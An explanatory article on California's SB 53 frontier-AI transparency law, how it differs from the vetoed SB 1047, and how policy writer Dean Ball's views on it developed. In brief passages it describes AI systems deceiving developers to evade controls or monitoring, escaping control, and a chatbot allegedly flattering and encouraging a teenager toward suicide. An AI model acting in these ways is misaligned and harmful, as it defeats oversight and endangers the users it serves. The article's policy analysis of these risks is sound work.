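# Dean Ball's support for California's SB 53 and how supporters and critics of AI regulation read it

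## What did SB 53 require, and how did it differ from SB 1047?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It requires the companies that build those models to publish information about them and report serious incidents to the state. The largest companies must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Exactly a year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to take safety precautions and made them liable for failures.

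Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state senate, wrote both bills. He describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Dean Ball, a US writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and backed SB 53 in 2025. Whether he changed his mind depends first on how much the two bills differ.

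### From the veto to the signature

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by the cost and amount of their computing. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he remained open to a state law based on evidence.

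That same month Newsom asked three academics to study the question: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group released a draft in March 2025 and, after public comment, a final version on June 17 (California Governor's Office, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. It favored public disclosure by developers, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. It called thresholds imperfect but necessary.

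The group was warier of thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its size. A size test might miss a small firm that builds an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. Trade associations later quoted this passage against SB 53 in a letter reprinted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly floor.

SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster when the Senate passed it in May 2025, by a 37–0 vote recorded in the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). In July, Wiener rewrote the bill around the working group's findings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that this version had a threshold for the computing used to train a model, but no dollar threshold. The Assembly's privacy committee then tightened some parts of the bill and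 loosened others. Its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats, and an exemption for companies with revenue below $100 million.

Most of the late cuts appeared in the version of the bill printed on September 5. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the law as a move towards their principles, in a statement accompanying the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). But SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticized in his veto of SB 1047, and added the kind of company-size test that the working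 group had cautioned against.

### The two texts compared

The final texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cover the same subject and use the same figure of 10^26 computing operations, but they differ on nearly everything else.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing cost; large fine-tunes of those models; operators of big computing clusters | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations, at any cost; heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
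| Before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, written safety protocol | No precondition for training; large developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Before release | Risk assessment and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | A transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework |
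| Liability | Damages and court orders, in suits by the Attorney General | No new liability for harm |
| Shutdown capability | Mandatory | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
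| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Penalties | For violations that cause harm or imminent danger, up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New public bodies | Board of Frontier Models; consortium to plan a public computing cluster | The consortium only |

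The row on the standard of conduct matters most. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, the legal standard for the precautions a sensible actor would take, so that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or something of similar gravity. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been decisive, so a company could have followed its protocol fully and still lost because the protocol was too weak.

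SB 53 has no counterpart to this. Its opening findings include a remark that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, but no operative section makes due care a duty. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, confirms that the bill imposes no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. Existing remedies survive, so an injured person can still sue under the common-law liability rules that courts have developed over time.

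SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, whether it brings in outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The framework addresses catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

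SB 53 also narrowed the duty to report incidents. SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which could have included the theft of a model's weights before anyone was hurt. SB 53 requires them to report such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. A notable exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. Senator Scott Wiener's office calls this requirement a world first.

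Under the enacted text of SB 53, the 10^26 operations explicitly include the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 7 x 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 x 10^26 does. SB 1047 had no rule for adding stages together, only a separate test for fine-tuning models it already covered.

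The way SB 53 counts computing bears on Ball's objection to the compute threshold. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, rely heavily on reinforcement learning after the first training run. SB 53 counts the computing used for that later training, but not the computing a finished model uses to answer questions.

### The late cuts

Between the July hearing and September 5, SB 53 lost a good deal of its force. Committee staff attributed the changes to "opposition concerns" in a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September *SB 53* (2025), which lists them:

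- The independent audits due to start in 2030 disappeared.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Outside auditors lost it too, along with the red-teamers whom companies hire to probe a model for weaknesses.
- The revenue line for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to redefine by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature yearly recommendations, starting by January 2027.
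- Developers no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models in internal use. Large ones send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.
- Some types of incident came to count only where they cause actual harm.
- Misleading statements about risk stopped being violations if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

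SB 53 also dropped a smaller proposal from July, when the committee wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. That proposal was already weaker than SB 1047, which would have required developers to have this ability. The final text of SB 53 does not require the ability or the disclosure.

Some of the later changes went against the industry. The July version set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the final version lowered it to more than 50. The September text also imposed a lighter set of duties on developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July amendments would have exempted.

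### What enforcement rests on

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

The last of these gives the law most of its force, and it is unusual because each company writes the rules it must follow. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to committee staff, and a framework that covered all ten matters thinly would probably satisfy it. A company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it cannot safely break its published commitments, which is a real constraint on a company whose commitments are already detailed.

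Without the audits SB 1047 would have required, the Attorney General must learn of violations from the companies' own publications, incident reports (which members of the public may also file) and employees who come forward. SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks, though California's general whistleblower law still covers the others. The new protection is fairly strong, because once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

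The sums are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can incur the penalty. Violations can add up, but the statute has no rule for counting them. Committee staff called the arrangement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's, which seems a fair description.

SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) urged the legislature to align the law with any national standards that keep its level of protection.

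### One company under both bills

A company with $200 million in annual revenue might train a general-purpose model with 2 x 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million.

SB 1047 would have applied to the company in full, because its coverage did not depend on revenue. Before training, the company would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, with a redacted copy available to the public. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model, or used it internally for much beyond training and evaluation. Each year it would have had to hire an independent auditor and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed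 by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. A first violation that caused harm or imminent danger could have cost it 10% of what it spent on computing, here more than $10 million, and a repeat violation more than $30 million. It could also have owed damages.

Under SB 53 the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as large developers. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against the employees the law protects. It does not need a safety framework or have to carry out a risk assessment. SB 53 sets no civil penalty if the company ignores the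 reporting duties, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

The July amendments would have treated this company as a large developer and required audits from 2030. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million removed it from that group. If the training run had cost $80 million instead, SB 53 would require more than SB 1047, because SB 53 would still require the short report and SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

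## What did Ball endorse, and what were his reservations?

Ball commented on SB 53 while the legislature was rewriting it, so the date of each remark matters. He had recently left the White House, where he had spent five months as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and restarted his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

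### The August review

On August 21, 2025, Ball reviewed SB 53 in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, together with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill by Assemblyman Alex Bores that was awaiting the governor's signature. He called both bills "technically sophisticated" in that review. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) repeated the phrase in October but omitted the words before it, "Unlike those laws".

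Ball was comparing SB 53 with laws on AI and mental health in Nevada and Illinois, which he thought were terrible. The Illinois law bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it defines therapy to include any service designed to improve someone's mental health. Ball asked how a chatbot company could comply when a lonely user asks for help cheering up. So he was praising SB 53 partly for asking developers to do things they can actually do.

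Ball also liked the substance of both bills, which matched his earlier calls for transparency about frontier AI and for rules that depend on features of the company. The bills left technical decisions to developers, who would write their own safety protocols and then have to follow them. Ball called this approach "pseudoregulatory" and thought it gave the United States just enough regulation to offer other governments a lighter alternative to the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers.

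Ball also had five complaints, and by the time Newsom signed the bill, the legislature had addressed two of them and part of a third. Ball feared that the audits planned for 2030 would turn safety protocols into a box-checking exercise, and the legislature removed the audits. He also expected a flood of reports about models deceiving their developers, and suggested limiting the reporting duty to deception that poses a material risk. The enacted law contains a very similar limit, though it is unclear whether the idea came from him.

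The legislature only partly addressed Ball's complaint about future lawmakers. He argued that once a state makes companies publish their own rules, it can easily start dictating what those rules contain. His example was a clause on disclosing whether a developer could promptly shut down its models. That clause was dropped, but a later legislature could restore it or add much more.

His other two complaints still apply to the final law. SB 53 focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which he did not think were the main ways AI was affecting the public. He doubted that voters would feel that AI had been regulated, and he expected the sponsors to return with further bills. He also worried about writing the assumptions of 2025 into law. A "frontier AI developer" in 2030 might build robots, and SB 53 could then become, "almost by mistake", society's first answer to how to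 regulate them.

Ball admitted that he did not entirely see whom these laws would help. But he found the catastrophic risks "believable enough" and thought governments should take them seriously. He concluded that the drafters deserved applause for their restraint, whether or not one agreed with the bills.

### September 2025

Around the start of September, Ball said in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that he was about 75% confident SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. He was right, as Newsom signed it on September 29. The governor had until mid-October to decide, so the forecast could have been wrong even if he signed the bill. One correct forecast is little evidence of anyone's general accuracy.

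In the same article, Ball returned to his doubt about what the bill could achieve politically. Transformer had pointed out that most people worry about losing their jobs, or about chatbots helping teenagers to kill themselves, and Ball did not think SB 53 would ease those worries. He accepted that the biological risk from AI was real, but could not picture the average American trusting AI companies more because they had to disclose how they reduce it. "That doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", he added, especially when the federal government was offering no coherent leadership on AI safety.

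Later that month he told TechCrunch that the bill was a "victory for reasonable voices". On September 24, after the legislature had passed it, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was "quite supportive of where SB 53 has ended up". He saw it as a modest step forward on governing frontier AI, and thought it healthy for public life that the bill had caused much less uproar than SB 1047. By then the bill no longer included the audits he had objected to. He attributed his support partly to the arrival of reasoning models and partly to better understanding between the two camps. But he regretted that the compute threshold had survived "despite my best efforts", and predicted that such thresholds would "age really poorly".

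### Why he disliked the compute threshold

Ball had made the argument before he joined the White House, in a paper that the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they build. Their main example of the wrong approach was SB 1047.

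They argued that training computing is a poor proxy for danger, and getting worse, though they accepted rough proxies in general because the law uses them constantly. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it was so small that its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Reasoning models also tend to do better when they have longer to think, and a count of training operations doesn't capture this.

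It can also be unclear what computing counts toward a threshold, such as when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a training run that failed halfway, or has a model that keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought lawmakers could answer such questions, but that different states would answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another even if both set the same threshold. Companies would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have a reason to investigate how companies train their models.

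SB 53's rule for adding training stages together settles part of this, but the law has no explicit rule for generated data or failed runs. The threshold will also cover more and more ordinary models as their training compute grows past 10^26 operations, unless the legislature raises it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued against regulating models based on whether they turn out to be dangerous instead of on computing power. Developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, when the public depends on them to look. They also argued that some risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or hundreds of small models might work together as one powerful system. They compared AI companies to banks, which US law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure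 inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky.

Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. The figure was only an illustration, but it shows how far this approach is from SB 53:

- A company spends $1.5 billion on research, has no revenue, and trains its largest model with 8 x 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not apply to it at all. The sample rule does.
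- A company spends $300 million on research, has $200 million in revenue, and trains a model with 2 x 10^26 operations. SB 53 gives it the lighter set of duties. The sample rule gives it none.

The second company illustrates the proposal's weak point, which is that a spending test can miss important small firms. Newsom's working group had given the same warning about size tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that cheaper methods might drive much of the coming progress, in which case spending could become a poor proxy too. They expected the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, which is plausible but uncertain.

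In August Ball praised SB 53 as entity-based, and in September he complained about its compute threshold. Both points are fair, because the heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute, and the safety framework covers some of the company's wider conduct. The paper had mentioned this sort of hybrid, with a trigger based on models and duties based on the company, as an intriguing possibility.

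### The federal proposal

After Newsom signed SB 53, Ball proposed his own national law in *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional. His proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act, has four parts.

Ball did not want a new statute on AI liability. He argued that AI companies lack the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields internet services from much liability for what their users post. People harmed by an AI system can already sue under the common law, and he thought this would be enough for at least the next few years. He had only recently come to this view of the common law.

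The next part, on safety disclosure, would require frontier developers to tell the public how they test for severe risks and reduce them. Ball said this part built on the California law, but he replaced the law's coverage rule with one based on annual spending on AI research and development. He gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and intends to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. Such a company might have hardly any revenue, so SB 53's heavier duties would probably not apply to it.

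The plan would also make developers of widely used language models publish a model specification, a document that describes how they intend the model to behave and any political or cultural constraints they have put on it. They would have to explain what they change for children and how they identify children. Developers could choose any behavior they liked, as long as they published it. This requirement would depend on the number of monthly users, so it could cover a popular maker of companion chatbots that spends too little on research to count as a frontier developer. Ball thought these matters, such as what a chatbot does when a child talks about suicide, concerned American families most. This part of the plan partly addresses his own complaint that disclosures about biological risk would not reassure anyone.

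In exchange, for three years states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws, such as those on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy, would still apply to AI, and a state could still decide how its own schools or therapists use it. The disclosure duties, unlike the ban on state laws, would be permanent.

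Ball could approve of what SB 53 requires and still want to stop states from passing more laws like it. A company usually sells the same model everywhere, and he did not want fifty legislatures telling it to change that model for their own residents. One disclosure rule adds little work for a company that already writes a safety framework, but dozens of different rules might add much more. The three-year ban would also have temporarily blocked what he had feared in August, that a state legislature would gradually turn disclosure into detailed regulation. He described transparency as a modest concession for the industry to make in exchange for the ban.

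It is unclear from the essay what would happen to SB 53 itself. Ball wrote that states could not "enact" such laws during the three years, which suggests that an existing law would survive but later copies would not be allowed. He acknowledged a bigger difficulty, which is that national law usually overrides state law where people agree on the right rules, and they do not agree on AI. He meant his plan to gain time. Its disclosure rules would have no end date, which is a little awkward for someone who told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency".

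In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft that would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). There is no sign that they took the three-year period from Ball.

### What he has said since

Ball began 2026 more critical of state laws. In *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, published in Hyperdimensional on January 15, he complained that legislators were now calling almost anything a "transparency" bill. One New York bill would make every developer of generative AI, including open-source projects, list the web address of every source of its training data. He did not mention SB 53, but he wanted Congress to override state laws broadly and noted that his own proposal would have blocked almost every bill he discussed.

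Ball returned to SB 53 on February 12 in the Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, about AI systems that help build their successors. He thought it important that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which was also law by then, covered risks from models that companies use internally. He was only half persuaded by critics' complaint that the laws set no safety standards, because he doubted that officials knew what the right standards were. He gave more weight to the complaint that nobody checks whether companies follow their own frameworks.

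To explain why, he imagined a law that made Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors, where investors would have no reason to believe the numbers. Something similar had just happened in AI. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model since SB 53 took effect, a safety group called The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken the law. Ball declined to judge the claim because he was advising an organization writing a report on how SB 53 was working. It bothered him that people were arguing about the claim online because there was no trusted body to settle it.

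He still thought the legislature had probably been right to delete the audits, since the drafts left open who would do them and who would vouch for the auditors. But he now expected outside checks to be warranted within a year or two. He wanted private organizations to do the checking under federal oversight, perhaps because insurers demanded it. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to an institute that works on AI verification and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup. He listed box-checking, his objection to audits in August, among the ways the idea could fail.

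By June he had gone further, according to SmarterX's summary of his essay *What Should Be Done*, and proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. That would fill the main gap he saw in SB 53 while leaving companies to write the frameworks. California has since passed two laws to credential and register AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

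## Did Ball change his mind, or had he held this view already?

Ball changed his mind, mostly in 2024, before SB 53 existed. In June of that year, he wanted Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. By October, days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he was asking for published safety plans and whistleblower protection, which are central to SB 53. His view of liability law changed separately, in 2025.

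### February to August 2024

Ball attacked SB 1047 as soon as the text came out, in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional. The first version was much harsher than the one Newsom vetoed. Before training a model, a developer had to state under penalty of perjury that it could not have a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. A developer that could not do this had to follow a long list of state rules. Ball thought nobody could honestly give such an assurance about a general-purpose tool, any more than Apple could guarantee that nobody would misuse a MacBook it had not yet built. He also thought the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

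In April he was more dismissive. In an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he called the bill's references to models that commit crimes on their own and weights that "escape" from data centers "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

By June, Ball was arguing that AI safety rules should be left to Congress. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) objected mainly that one state's view of the risks would bind the whole country. They also doubted that California could hire the necessary experts and feared a patchwork of state rules. They wanted Congress to bar states from licensing models, setting mandatory safety standards or, in most cases, making developers liable for what users do. Though more optimistic themselves, they conceded that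 SB 1047 was "a good bet" for anyone convinced that AI posed a substantial near-term risk of catastrophe and that preventing it was worth delaying useful systems.

Ball also helped draft a federal bill along these lines. One of his co-authors, Brian Chau, introduced it in the newsletter From the New World, writing that stopping SB 1047 was not enough and that state laws like it should be illegal. The proposal included a "rebuttable presumption" of user responsibility, meaning that if someone used a model to harm another person, a court would start by assuming that the user was responsible. The developer might share the blame if the user could show that the model had failed.

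Around the same time, in Hyperdimensional's *Where I Stand on the Biggest AI Issues*, Ball predicted that AI would be able to do most computer-based work within about a decade. Yet he thought AI's biggest threat to the West was a debt crisis caused by rising interest rates, which he ranked above bioweapons. To reduce biological risk, he preferred regulating DNA synthesis machines to regulating AI models. He did not want "a small group of anxious zealots" to rush the country into action. Neither this essay nor the June article proposed that AI companies publish their safety plans.

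In August, Ball debated the amended bill with Steve Newman and Nathan Calvin, whose organization had co-sponsored it, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. The host still introduced Ball as a prominent critic.

### October 2024

Ball sounded different on a Lawfare podcast published on October 4, five days after the veto, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He said some criticism of Senator Wiener had been unfair, though he thought Wiener had refused to change the bill's core until very late. He credited the AI company Anthropic with prompting the best amendments. Anthropic had complained, for example, that the whistleblower rules covered janitors, and that a company could face serious liability for a small procedural violation even if its model had harmed nobody.

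The amended bill required companies to publish their safety plans, which Ball called "just a good idea in general for the industry". He thought lawmakers might achieve something useful if they could "disentangle" the better ideas, naming whistleblower protection and audits, at least of the safety plans, from the rest of the bill. He preferred a federal law but allowed that a state might pass one. In June, he and Rozenshtein had called states the wrong level of government for such decisions.

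Ball saw the fight over SB 1047 as largely a dispute about how capable future AI would become, and people inside the leading companies knew far more about that than he did. He argued for transparency to narrow that gap before anyone wrote detailed rules.

Ball still had serious objections to SB 1047. He said nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a new technology, or when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster. He could not see how the bill would allow open-source versions of the much stronger models he expected in three or four years.

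On October 15 he published a transparency plan with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about SB 1047. They proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

- Companies would tell the public when a model in development first reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan.
- They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
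- They would publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments for why a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary.
- Whistleblower protection would start from the final text of SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal went further than SB 53 in places. SB 53 lets large developers send the state their summaries of risks from internal models in confidence, while Ball and Kokotajlo wanted public versions of the safety cases. SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have. But Ball and Kokotajlo said companies could adopt any of the measures voluntarily, and they proposed no penalties. The article is strong evidence that Ball already wanted this kind of disclosure, and weaker evidence that he wanted a law requiring it.

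Ball had not come to support SB 1047 itself. After the veto, he called it "a sweeping bill" that tried to do too much, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, whose board he sat on. He also worried that regulating AI would become just another left-wing cause.

### His own explanation

Ball explained his support for SB 53 on September 18, 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He wrote that in 2024 he had suspected models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but had not been confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support a law. Models then lacked what he called "system 2 reasoning", slow thinking that involves reflecting, catching mistakes and backtracking. He said he had publicly committed to changing his position if models acquired it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, he immediately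 suspected it was the breakthrough he had described, and a few weeks of reflection and experiments convinced him.

That is a good way to change your mind, if he did set the test in advance. He didn't mention such a commitment in Hyperdimensional that February, in his June article or in TIME, though he may have made it elsewhere.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast six days later, he added that the late amendments to SB 1047 had already softened his opposition from stark to moderate, and that by the end he could see a plausible case for the bill. He said he and its backers had also come to understand each other better. He now thought he had been a little too optimistic about the training method behind o1, but it had convinced him that superhuman coding or mathematics was within sight. He predicted that stronger versions of existing reasoning models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem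 about prime numbers. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026.

The dates complicate the idea that o1 changed Ball's mind. OpenAI released o1-preview about two weeks before the veto, so Ball could have changed his position on SB 1047 while Newsom was still deciding. Instead, on the October podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, he used o1 as evidence against the bill's compute threshold. The o1 models beat every rival on benchmarks, yet they seemed too small for the bill to cover. He called the risks of AI serious in the same conversation, but he did not say that o1 had made him more worried.

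These two uses of o1 are compatible, because a small model that reasons well is reason both to expect danger sooner and to distrust a rule based on training computation. Ball also says he needed a few weeks to make up his mind, so he may not have done so by early October. But he and Kokotajlo still disagreed about SB 1047 in mid-October, a month after o1's release. Most likely, o1 made him more willing to accept some law on catastrophic risk, but he still thought SB 1047 was the wrong one. California then had no similar bill for him to support until July 2025, when Wiener rewrote SB 53.

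### What moved and what stayed

| Issue | 2024 | 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No proposal in June; clear support by October | Supported SB 53's disclosure duties | Moved before SB 53 |
| Urgency of the risk | Optimistic in June; "serious" by October | Confident enough to support a law | Moved, by his account from September 2024 |
| Liability | Presume that the user is responsible | Rely on the existing common law | Moved by August 2025 |
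| Compute thresholds | Criticized them in October, citing o1 | Still opposed | Stayed |
| State or federal rules | Congress should override the states | Same preference, but supported a state law | Mostly stayed |
| Audits | Potentially worth saving from SB 1047 | Objected to SB 53's planned audits | Moved away, then back in 2026 |

The change in Ball's view of risk was narrower than it looks in the table. He told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%, but he still thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity by itself. He worried more about misuse, and joked that if terrorists caused a pandemic with AI, nobody would get much comfort from suing them. SB 53 also covers models that commit serious crimes without human oversight or escape their developers' control, which are close to the scenarios he had called science fiction in April 2024.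 He evidently supported the law without thinking that every risk it covers was equally likely.

Ball has consistently opposed compute thresholds since October 2024, but in his first attack on SB 1047 he objected to a rule based on performance. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that performed about as well on standard tests. Ball objected to the performance rule in Hyperdimensional because it would cover efficient models from startups. Yet that kind of rule could have covered o1-mini, which he later used as an example against counting computation. The final bill dropped the rule. Ball later favored looking at the company instead of the model, as he and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025.

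Ball's support for SB 53 was a real concession on federal preemption. In June 2024, he and Rozenshtein wanted to preempt state laws that imposed "mandatory standards or safety procedures" on frontier models. Their plan might well have blocked SB 53, which prescribes no particular standard but requires large developers to write a safety framework and follow it. In late 2025, Ball was still asking Congress to restrict state AI laws in "Be It Enacted."

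Ball's position on audits is hard to explain either as a change of mind or as a view he already held. He may have liked the idea of audits all along and disliked only the version in SB 53. But someone who had read only his October 2024 remarks would probably have expected him to welcome those audits, or at least to ask for better ones.

### Liability

Ball admitted in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that he had been confused about liability during the SB 1047 debate. People had argued as if AI companies were safe from lawsuits unless a legislature intervened, but he concluded that the companies could already be sued. This alarmed him at first, and in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* he warned that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt".

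He was much more favorable toward tort law on August 28, 2025, when he discussed a new lawsuit in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Ball stressed that OpenAI had not yet given its side, but he saw the case as "the tort system working as designed".

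Ball argued that lawmakers try to guess which harms a new technology will cause and often guess wrong. One of the main issues in the Raine case was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and go along with them. Ball pointed out that none of SB 1047, SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act mentioned it, and he included his own writing in the criticism. Courts, by contrast, deal with harms that have already happened. He compared this to OpenAI's practice of releasing models gradually so that society can learn from experience.

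Ball stood by his earlier criticisms and still thought that unchecked lawsuits could crush the American AI industry. In August he wanted legislation to guide judges in applying tort law to AI, but his proposal that autumn in "Be It Enacted" included no such guidance. In the same piece, he mentioned his recent "change of heart regarding the common law", probably a reference to the essay on the Raine case.

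Ball did change his mind, though he had held part of this view already. The 2024 draft bill already left AI liability for the common law to settle in the long run, as From the New World reported. But it called for Congress to favor developers in the early cases, and Ball's 2025 proposal did not. The Raine case also shows a gap in the earlier idea, because the draft was written for cases where a user harms somebody else, and here the user was the person harmed.

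None of this explains why he supported SB 53. He had praised the bill a week before he wrote about the lawsuit, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. His new view probably made that omission easier to defend, because he now thought injured people already had a workable remedy.

### How others read the shift

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, presented Ball's support for SB 53 as a change of mind, because Ball had opposed SB 1047 and now supported its "spiritual successor". Wiblin thought that SB 53 did a little less than the earlier bill, but that, because of reasoning models, Ball had also come to think the risks might arrive fairly soon.

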